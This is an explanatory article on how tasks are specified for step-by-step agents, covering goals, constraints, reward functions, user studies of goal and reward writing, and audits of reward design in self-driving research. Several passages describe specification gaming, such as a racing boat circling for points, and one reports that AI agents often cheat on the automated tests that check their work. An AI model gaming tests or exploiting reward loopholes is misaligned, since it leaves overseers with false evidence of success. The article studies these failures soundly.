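# Specifying tasks for sequential decision-making agents: goals and constraints, reward functions, and example trajectories

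## What it means to specify a task for an agent that acts step by step

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Examples include a robot arm that sorts parcels, a chess program, and a language model that types commands into a computer until it has finished a job. Somebody has to define what counts as doing the job well. That person or organisation is the specifier, and what they provide to define it, such as a formula, a set of numbers, a recorded example or a sentence, is the specification.

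Task specifications vary in how much they spell out. An abstract specification states which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable and leaves the rest to the agent. A full specification assigns a value to every step or lays out the whole course of action in advance. The choice of how much to specify matters. In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) argued that the main obstacle to building something like a robot butler is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, and that hardware and learning algorithms are secondary obstacles.

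### The agent and its environment

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the textbook account. An invented example can introduce the parts of an MDP. A robot in a bedroom should carry a suitcase to the study and keep off the wet floor. From the landing outside the bedroom, a freshly mopped corridor leads straight to the study, and a longer, dry route runs through the kitchen, the dining room and the hall.

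Each state of this MDP records which room the robot occupies and whether it still holds the suitcase. The actions are the robot's moves. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, a move towards the kitchen might succeed 95 times in 100 and otherwise leave the robot stuck on the door sill. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, such as whether the wheels are wet if that will matter later.

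A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including rooms the robot may never enter. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from one run. To compare trajectories, the agent adds up the rewards along each of them, and the total is the return. Later rewards usually count for less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. The return is then

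G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the robot receives +10 on the step that brings the suitcase into the study, −1 for each step onto the wet floor and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9 and moves that always succeed. The corridor route takes three moves, with rewards 0, −1 and 10, so its return is 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2. The kitchen route takes five moves, with no reward until the last, so its return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. An agent that maximises return will take the wet corridor, because two extra moves of delay reduce the return by more than the penalty does. If the penalty were 2, the return of the corridor route would drop to 6.3, and the robot would go through the kitchen.

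### The suitcase task in seven forms

The reward function is only one way to hand over this task.

| Form | The suitcase task | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The suitcase is in the study. | The end state | The route, the time taken, the wet floor |
| Constraint | The robot is never on the wet floor. | One thing to avoid | Everything else, including whether the suitcase moves at all |
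| Temporal formula, in words | Keep off the wet floor until the suitcase is in the study. | The end state, and what must hold on the way | The choice among dry routes; anything after delivery |
| Reward function | +10 for delivery, −2 for each step on the wet floor, 0 otherwise. | A value for every step | The route, which the agent must work out from the numbers |
| Complete trajectory | Bedroom, landing, kitchen, dining room, hall, study. | Every move | The reason for the route; what to do if the kitchen door is shut |
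| Comparison | The kitchen route is better than the corridor route. | The order of two trajectories | The reason, and the rank of every other trajectory |
| English sentence | "Take the suitcase to the study, and mind the wet floor." | Whatever the words settle for the agent | Whether "mind" means "avoid" or "go slowly"; which suitcase, if there are two |

The task needs both the goal and the constraint, because a robot could satisfy the constraint by never leaving the bedroom, or reach the goal by splashing down the corridor. The temporal formula joins them with the word "until". *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) specifies tasks of this form, in which the agent must avoid bad states on its way to a goal. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on rewards built from logical formulas, describes a task that closely resembles the suitcase task.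 An agent must pick up a box in one place and deliver it to another, which the paper writes as "Do A, then B".

A reward function requires the specifier to assign numerical values to what matters, but the agent can then resolve every trade-off by calculation. Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to teach the agent how to do the task. In their chess example, the designer should reward only winning, because an agent that also earns points for capturing pieces may find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

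A complete trajectory specifies every move but not the reasons behind them. The kitchen route fits "avoid wet floors", but it equally fits "avoid corridors" and "always pass through the kitchen". *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from both demonstrations and language, starts from the problem that many different reward functions can account for the same demonstration. Asking for a better demonstration is of limited help. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the researchers told participants which feature of the task the robot had failed to understand and asked for a demonstration that focused on it. Participants' behaviour on the other features then became less constrained. Language can be ambiguous too. If a person tells a robot arm to "stay away", as *Masked IRL* notes, the robot cannot tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the human.

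### The task and the signal that conveys it

So far "the task" has meant both what the specifier has in mind and what the specifier writes down. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the two by imagining Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he receives. They ask first what a task is for Alice, and then which signal can express that task to Bob. They propose to treat reward as an answer to the second question, leaving Alice free to think of her task in some other way. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) likewise distinguish the case in which the relevant preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the maximising.

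How might Alice think of her task? Abel and colleagues offer three answers:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that deliver the suitcase without touching the wet floor;
- an ordering of policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid strictly;
- an ordering of trajectories, which can also capture how the agent reaches a goal, for instance within how many steps.

A task specification may need to include more than a goal or a single best policy, because neither ranks the failures. For example, in a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still.

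In the suitcase example, with the penalty at 2, the robot's best route is the one Alice wants. A robot that stays in the bedroom forever has a return of 0, while wet delivery has a return of 6.3. If Alice would rather have no delivery than a wet one, the reward function conveys her favourite policy but ranks these two in the wrong order. She needs a penalty above 9 to make the return for wet delivery negative. The full ordering matters in practice because a robot that has not finished learning, or that finds the kitchen locked, will do something other than follow its best route. For some tasks, no choice of rewards conveys what is wanted if the reward may depend only on the current step.

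Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow from linguistics the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning, and apply it to task specifications. In their account, rewards are form, and they get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that the whole reward function refers to. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward in the suitcase task by ten changes the numbers but keeps every policy's rank, so the meaning stays the same.

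Task specifications with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two are nearly equivalent, but the second is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Small changes in the form of a specification can also change its meaning unintentionally. Designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps that look helpful, so that the agent learns faster. Suppose the robot earns a bonus for each move towards the study. Unless it loses the same amount when it moves away, it can collect points indefinitely by going back and forth. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on the form such bonuses must take to keep the best behaviour the same whatever the environment. In *Specification gaming*,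 Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a boat-racing game where the bonuses did not take this form. The designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

### Wrong, too little, too much

A specification is misspecified when its best solution is not the behaviour the specifier meant. The suitcase reward with a penalty of 1 is misspecified, because the best trajectory under it runs through the wet corridor. A specification is underspecified when the intended behaviour and unintended ones satisfy it equally well, and overspecified when it contains more than is needed to pick out the intended behaviour. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) define these faults formally in *Goals vs. Rewards* and point out that underspecification can bring unexpected behaviour, while overspecification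 can stop the agent from finding a creative solution. For example, a robot that must go through the kitchen will ignore a shorter dry route across the balcony.

Whether a goal is underspecified or misspecified can depend on the agent as well as on the wording. The goal "the suitcase is in the study" is underspecified for a planner that accepts any successful plan, since wet and dry routes both achieve it. The same goal is misspecified for a planner that looks for the shortest plan, as planning programs commonly do, since that plan takes the wet route.

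Specifiers often want to leave some choices to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising results. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both agents used freedom that the specification had left them. Krakovna and colleagues place the two results on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell desirable novelty from undesirable novelty. The distinction depends on whether the specifier is pleased with the result.

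Gaps in a specification also differ in how easy they are to notice. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete specifications for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five language models in four harnesses (a harness is the software that manages a model's context and its use of tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Gaps in the goal cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, though some of that loss reflects sensible behaviour, since agents that stopped to ask a question received no reply. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. A specifier is therefore likely to notice a missing goal, but can easily overlook a missing constraint because the agent completes the task almost as often as before.

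### Four questions to ask of a specification

A task description in English takes seconds to write, but a reward function is harder because it has to measure everything that matters in a common unit. Littman and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a meaningful value on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formal ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. It argues that none is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, so someone who chooses a more expressive one may end up with an objective the agent cannot learn from.

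An agent given a reward function has to learn which policy yields the most reward. If it is instead given a demonstration, a comparison or a sentence, it also has to infer what the specifier cared about. An agent that infers this incorrectly can still perform the wrong task flawlessly.

A reward function that works in one environment may fail in another. If the dry route takes seven moves instead of five, its return falls to about 5.3, and the penalty of 2, which worked before, now sends the robot back through the wet corridor. A penalty of 10 would still work here, but large penalties don't always help. Littman and colleagues construct a case with two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal cleanly unless the agent slips, in which case it stays in a bad state forever. The specifier wants the best chance of reaching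 the goal without touching a bad state at all, so the second action is always right. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a 10% chance of slipping, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right choice. At 30% no penalty does, because a stuck agent is penalized again at every step, so raising the penalty lowers the return of the right action more than that of the wrong one. Abel and colleagues proved more generally that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know exactly which environment Bob will work in before she can write his reward function.

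## People without AI training write goals and rewards for simple robots

Researchers have often assumed that ordinary people find goals easier to write than reward functions. Everyone talks about goals, while reward functions usually come from engineers who adjust them by trial and error. Rani and colleagues tested the assumption with 30 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Fifteen wrote goals and rewards for robots, and the other fifteen read finished goals and rewards and predicted what the robot would do. Most participants had little background in the field, though five of the fifteen writers had taken a course in AI.

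### Three small worlds and two ways to fill in a form

The study used three simulated worlds. In the first, a robot picks up a suitcase and drops it off elsewhere in a small workspace. In the second, a robot stacks blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car picks up a passenger and drops them off, and must keep enough charge in its battery for the trip. Each world had six or seven conditions that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including "exit the task", which ended the run. An action taken in the same state always had the same effect.

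Each writer watched a video of a robot and wrote a specification meant to produce the same behaviour. In the goal interface, they listed the facts the robot had to achieve. In the reward interface, they filled in a table of facts against actions, where each cell held the score for taking that action while that fact was true. For example, one cell might hold 50 points for exiting the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. When several facts were true, their scores for the action were added together. Everyone used both interfaces in all three worlds, which produced 45 goals and 45 reward functions.

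### Correct, underspecified and overspecified, defined by trace

Rani and colleagues build their definitions on the trace, their word for the trajectory that a plan or policy produces from the starting state. The best solution for a goal is the shortest series of actions that ends with every goal fact true. The best solution for a reward function is the policy with the highest return. Given a target trace, such as the behaviour in a video:

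- a specification is correct if the target is the trace of an optimal solution, and misspecified otherwise;
- it is underspecified if another optimal solution would produce a different trace;
- it is overspecified if the target is the only optimal trace but a smaller specification would also single it out, where size means the number of facts in a goal or of non-zero cells in a reward table.

Predicting behaviour is the same problem in reverse: given a specification and a trace, decide whether the trace is optimal.

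The second definition is very strict. If two dry routes to the study are equally short and the suitcase's owner does not mind which one the robot takes, the goal "the suitcase is in the study" has two optimal traces. It therefore counts as underspecified, although it omits nothing the owner wants. Abel and colleagues can represent the owner's indifference with a set of acceptable policies, but a single target trace cannot represent it.

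Rani and colleagues warn that overspecification can prevent creative solutions, but by their definition (the third), the longer specification and the shorter one both leave exactly one best trace. The extra detail therefore makes no difference until the environment changes. For example, a goal that lists both "the robot is in the study" and "the suitcase is in the study" does no harm until somebody cuts a hatch in the wall and the robot could push the suitcase through without entering.

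### What people got right and wrong

| Task | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study (15 people, 45 of each form) | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, first follow-up (5 people, 15 of each) | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, second follow-up (15 people, 15 of each) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour (15 people, 45 of each) | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals than with reward functions. In the main study, only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 reward functions.

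The commonest error is easy to see with the suitcase. The robot picks it up, carries it and puts it down. Many people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts to be achieved, since that fact did become true in the video. It became false again at the end, however, and no plan can leave a suitcase both put down and in the robot's grip. According to Rani and colleagues, 75% of the incorrect goals added wrong facts, while hardly any left out a necessary one. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.027%, presumably a slip for 2.7%, which would be one of the 37 incorrect goals.)

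These participants had described what should happen during the job, but the form was only for how it should end. This mistake matters less in a reward table, because points for something temporarily true can be combined with points for the outcome without spoiling the result. But an impossible goal is easier to detect, because a planning program can report that no plan exists. A wrong reward table still produces some behaviour, so somebody has to watch the robot to notice the mistake.

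The same error appeared in a much larger study, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 409 people each programmed a simulated household robot using one of four interfaces. When people only had to state goals, 59.9% of programs were correct, and 34% of the people who failed had written a goal for every step instead of the desired end state. When people also had to list the relevant states and actions, 50.7% of programs were correct, and 37.7% of those who failed made the same mistake. People who wrote step-by-step instructions did best, with 72.4% of programs correct. These results show that procedural goals were not limited to the fifteen people and one form in the earlier study. The study did not compare goals with numerical rewards, because its designers feared that numbers would overwhelm people and offered three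 priority levels instead.

Perhaps people write steps when asked for an end state because they expect a machine to need them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The participants gave the colleague the general intent and left room to explore. They gave the AI rigid, exhaustive instructions because they doubted that it could infer what they meant or set priorities. Someone with the same doubts might list "holding the suitcase" so that the robot does not skip that step. This is a conjecture, because the study looked at long documents about open-ended projects and did not have an AI carry out the instructions.

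The first follow-up by Rani and colleagues suggests a simpler cause. Many people in the main study had probably lost track of which facts still held at the end. When the researchers added animations to the videos to show which facts became false along the way, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right.

The second follow-up used only the suitcase world, and people scored facts alone instead of pairs of facts and actions. Goals and rewards tied at 10 of 15 correct. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions in the original table had helped people write rewards, and that scoring states alone is harder. Their numbers support this only weakly, because the share of correct rewards was higher than in the main study. Rewards lost their lead because goals had improved even more.

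### Two different marking schemes

In the main study, the researchers marked goals against a list of the right facts, so a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong even if the robot would have behaved exactly as in the video. They marked reward tables by behaviour. For each table, they computed the best policy with value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving MDPs, and accepted the table if the resulting trajectory matched the video. They also accepted four tables that allowed several best trajectories.

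This favours rewards only slightly. If those four tables are counted as wrong, 17 of 45 rewards (37.8%) are still correct. If the one goal that apparently lacked a fact is counted as correct, goals rise to 9 of 45 (20%). Most of the gap comes from the passing facts, and it disappeared once the videos made those facts easier to follow. The samples are too small to establish that people write both forms equally well. Still, the study found no evidence that people write goals more accurately, which is surprising because many researchers had assumed they do.

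### Goals feel easier

Goals took people less effort to write than rewards. In the main study, people took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 seconds to fill in a reward table. They also rated their workload on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index. NASA combines these scales into one weighted score, but Rani and colleagues report them separately and use "cognitive load" to mean the mental demand scale alone. On that scale, which runs from 0 to 20, goals averaged 9.4 and rewards 12.7. Effort, frustration and time pressure were also higher for rewards. Thirteen of the fifteen writers found goals easier to specify, and eleven found them more intuitive.

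The statistical tests treat the 45 answers as independent although each person gave three, so they overstate the certainty somewhat. The difference in time appeared again in both follow-ups, but the difference in mental demand was significant only in the second.

People also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. If higher numbers mean more success on this scale, as the other answers suggest, they felt more successful writing goals, even though more than four out of five attempts at goals had failed. That confidence would give them little reason to check their goals.

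Reading a specification was much easier than writing one. Participants saw a correct goal or reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 42 out of 45 times for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards. Neither mental demand nor time differed significantly between the two, but thirteen of the fifteen participants still thought goals were easier to predict from.

Seeing the resulting behaviour may not be enough for people to catch errors in their own specifications, even if they read specifications this well. Ayalew and colleagues let participants watch simulations of the robot before submitting a program, and about 40% of the goal-only programs were still wrong.

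### What the small worlds left out

Rani and colleagues had also predicted that people would underspecify more often than overspecify, but they found the opposite. In the main study, 6 of the 8 correct goals and 16 of the 21 correct rewards contained more than the minimum, as did every correct specification in the follow-ups. The interface probably explains much of this. With six or seven facts on the screen, it was easy to select one too many and hard to overlook one. In a real house, nobody could list every relevant fact, and someone choosing from a menu could not mention a wet floor if the menu left it out.

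The worlds also ruled out loops, a common problem when people give points for intermediate steps. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. Their feedback was better explained by a model in which people use rewards to judge single actions than by one in which they intend the learner to maximise its total reward. Someone who rewards single actions might give 5 points each time the robot picks up the suitcase and 10 points for delivering it. If the robot can put the suitcase down and pick it up again, and the discount factor is 0.9, repeating this forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 26. Picking it up once and delivering it is worth less than 15.

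The researchers had also already chosen which facts to measure, so participants didn't have to. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, write that reward design is still done mostly by experts, and they propose a process for non-experts that starts with choosing what to measure. For example, a person who wants a car to avoid tolls asks why that matters, arrives at "minimize cost", and decides to measure the price of the trip in dollars. An algorithm then removes redundant measures. Finally, the person answers questions about which of two invented trajectories is better, and a second algorithm works out the weights from the answers, so nobody has to write down a number. Shi and Knox present the theory without a user study. In their framework, the participants who filled in reward tables did only the last step, setting the weights, and did it by hand.

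### Whether rewards can express more than goals

Rani and colleagues think better interfaces for rewards would be worth building because reward functions can express more than goals. They support this with two propositions.

One of them is meant to turn any correct goal into a correct reward function. It gives the exit action a positive score for each goal fact and sets every other cell of the table to zero. Because of the discount factor, the agent should then reach the goal and exit as soon as it can. This works when the goal is a single fact. With several facts the scores add up, so the agent is also rewarded for exiting when only some of them are true. Suppose the suitcase should be in the study and the robot back in the bedroom, where it started, and each fact is worth 10 points on exit. If the corridor is closed, the trip through the kitchen takes ten moves there and back, and the return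 is at most 0.9¹⁰ × 20, or about 7. Exiting at once, without moving the suitcase, is worth 10. The paper's text describes a reward for exiting only in states that satisfy the whole goal, which would solve the problem, but its formula rewards each fact separately.

The other proposition concerns traces that no goal can produce. If a trace contains a detour, a shorter route leads to the same end state, so no optimal plan includes the detour. Rani and colleagues need a reward function that makes the detour optimal, and they choose the one that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same return, so all of them are optimal, including the one with the detour.

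This satisfies their definition of a correct specification, but the all-zero reward is as underspecified as a reward can be. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inferring rewards from behaviour, calls such functions "silly" because they fit any behaviour. Abel and colleagues' stricter test requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one, so the all-zero reward passes only if all policies are acceptable.

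The claim still holds, but it needs a better example. The kitchen route to the study takes two more moves than the wet corridor and ends in the same state, so no goal can select it unless the facts include something like "the wheels are dry". A penalty of 2 for the wet floor makes the kitchen route strictly better. More generally, a reward function that can depend on the whole state can give 0 to every action on the desired trace and −1 to every other action in every state. If the trace never visits a state twice, any departure from it lowers the return, so the desired trace is the only optimal one. The table that participants filled in is less flexible. It adds up scores for single facts, so it cannot always treat one state differently from others that share its facts.

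## How experts write reward functions: driving research and a grid-world study

Experts also write reward functions that favour the wrong behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines published reward functions from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards which actions to take. The team reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten closely and asked the papers' authors for missing details. Reward functions for driving are hard to write because a single number has to cover progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passengers' comfort and effects on people outside the car.

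### Eight checks for a reward function

| Check | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of for its results | Points for staying in the middle of the lane |
| Preference orderings | People and the reward function rank two trajectories differently | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Indifference points | The reward function accepts far more risk than people do | Driving scores higher than staying at home even if half of all trips end in a crash |
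| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly and earns more by it | A car circles to collect the same progress points again |
| Missing attributes | Nothing in the reward function measures an outcome that matters | The car brakes violently because comfort earns nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same dent |
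| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the rewards until the agent learns well | Weights that changed after every training run |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits part of the task definition | No discount factor, or no rule for when a run ends |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while one that fails any of the last four only warrants a closer look.

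### Points for good driving habits

The check for unsafe shaping follows Sutton and Barto's advice, which they illustrated with chess, to reward the result and leave the method to the agent. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping and another two arguably did. Their reward functions gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight ahead, or took points away for changing lanes. Driving this way is usually reasonable, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

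A penalty for using fuel can also conflict with safety, for example when a car has to accelerate to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues distinguish this penalty from a reward for staying in the centre of the lane. Fuel is a real cost, so an agent that trades it against other real costs at the right rates is doing what the specifier wants. Nobody values the centre of the lane for its own sake, so an agent that gives up something valuable to stay there has made things worse.

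Shaping can be safe if it takes a particular form, called potential-based, which the 1999 result by Ng and colleagues established. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a then becomes

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ the discount factor. Take the suitcase robot, with γ = 0.9, a potential of 0 for the bedroom and 2 for the landing. Moving out to the landing earns a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Moving back costs 2, and because this happens one step later it counts as 1.8. The round trip therefore earns nothing.

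The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, provided that the run never ends or ends in a state with potential 0. Every trajectory from the same start therefore loses the same amount, so their order does not change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, not only the best policy, but also shows that the ranking can change when the behaviours start from different states.

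Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping bonuses from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the bonuses changed the best policy. One team did report that its racing car failed to find the fastest line because the reward function encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

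Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an agent earns a high reward in a way the specifier did not want. Knox and colleagues prefer "loophole", because "reward hacking" implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly maximised a flawed reward function.

The best-known case is the boat race mentioned earlier, from the game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers had assumed the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat instead circled to hit the same targets. It caught fire, collided with other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

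Krakovna and colleagues classify this as badly designed shaping. In OpenAI's account, however, the points for targets came from the game itself, which did not directly reward progress around the course. The designers needed a reward for finishing, because a potential-based version of the target bonuses would have stopped the circling but, with no other reward, would have made every policy equally good.

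Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so a reward function that seemed adequate may fail with a better agent. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. Rogero also reports that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often.

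### A crash or a parked car

To check preference orderings, Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories that people rank easily. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the ten closely studied papers gave enough information to work out both returns, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. (The calculation leaves out discounting, which is the usual treatment of tasks with a definite end, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training.)

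A reward function can favor crashing over standing still if the points for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty, or if the car loses points for standing still. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses a point for every second of waiting and 50 points for a collision, then after a minute it has lost more points than it would have by driving straight into the obstacle.

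The other two reward functions put the trajectories in the right order, but that doesn't show how much risk they accept. An indifference point does. It is the chance of success at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe alternative. If p is the chance of arriving and 1 − p the chance of crashing, the indifference point satisfies

return for staying = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

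Suppose a car earns 100 points for arriving, loses 50 for a crash and gets 0 for staying at home. These numbers rank the three outcomes correctly. If p is the probability of arriving rather than crashing, driving and staying at home have the same expected reward when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. The reward function therefore favours driving unless more than two drives in three end in a crash.

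Knox and colleagues convert indifference points into kilometres per crash to compare them with human drivers. If the trips in this example are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, one completed trip and two crashes cover 20 km, or 10 km per crash. A specifier who demands 100,000 km per crash would need a crash penalty of about a million points, so that one crash balances about 10,000 successful trips.

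Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old would have counted as acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, based on a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But the gap is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

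Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if it loses a million points for every crash, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the definition of the task should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

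The designer still has to find the true value. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and that many others weighted the terms by hand, with no intuitive guidelines for choosing the weights. One alternative is to limit collisions with a constraint instead of a weight, as in the video-game case below. Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

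A common unit doesn't settle what to measure, though. Suppose a car earns points in proportion to how far it gets along the route. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. According to the audit, the cancellations would be far preferable.

### Designing by trial and error

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed and removed them. Eight teams explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They added up several terms, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in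 reinforcement learning, and 22 of them (92%) had designed their most recent reward function this way.

Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward function when watching the agent teaches the designer something about the task. They also accept trial and error for shaping bonuses that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. But they worry that a designer who tunes the reward itself may overfit it, fitting it so closely to one learning algorithm, training time or environment that it works badly elsewhere. For example, a designer may test candidates in short training runs and then train the final agent for much longer, which gives it time to find a loophole that never appeared in the tests.

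Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with some walls in between. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

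A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously did not match the task, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one and ranked the reward functions by how much time the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the experiment.

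The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones. Agreement between them was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. But three of the four comparisons changed the discount factor, which changes the return and so can change which policy is best. The disagreement in those three may therefore not come from the learning algorithm. The fourth comparison changed only the learning rate (how strongly each new experience alters what the agent has learned), and agreement was still only 0.11.

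A comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions gave values between −0.08 and 0.25. With one of these reward functions, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 28 of every 200 steps without hunger during training, while agents trained with A2C spent about 3. A reward function that works for one team may therefore be useless to another that uses a different algorithm. Comparisons between algorithms can also be unfair if the designer tuned the reward function on one of them.

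### Why judging each step by itself goes wrong

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to solve Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

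To test whether a reward function encoded the task, the researchers computed its best policy and checked that it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true measure did. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) failed to encode the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

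The participants' comments help explain why. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match its rank. Two of the resulting reward functions appear below, beside the true measure.

| Condition | True measure | Participant P25 | Participant P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
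| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

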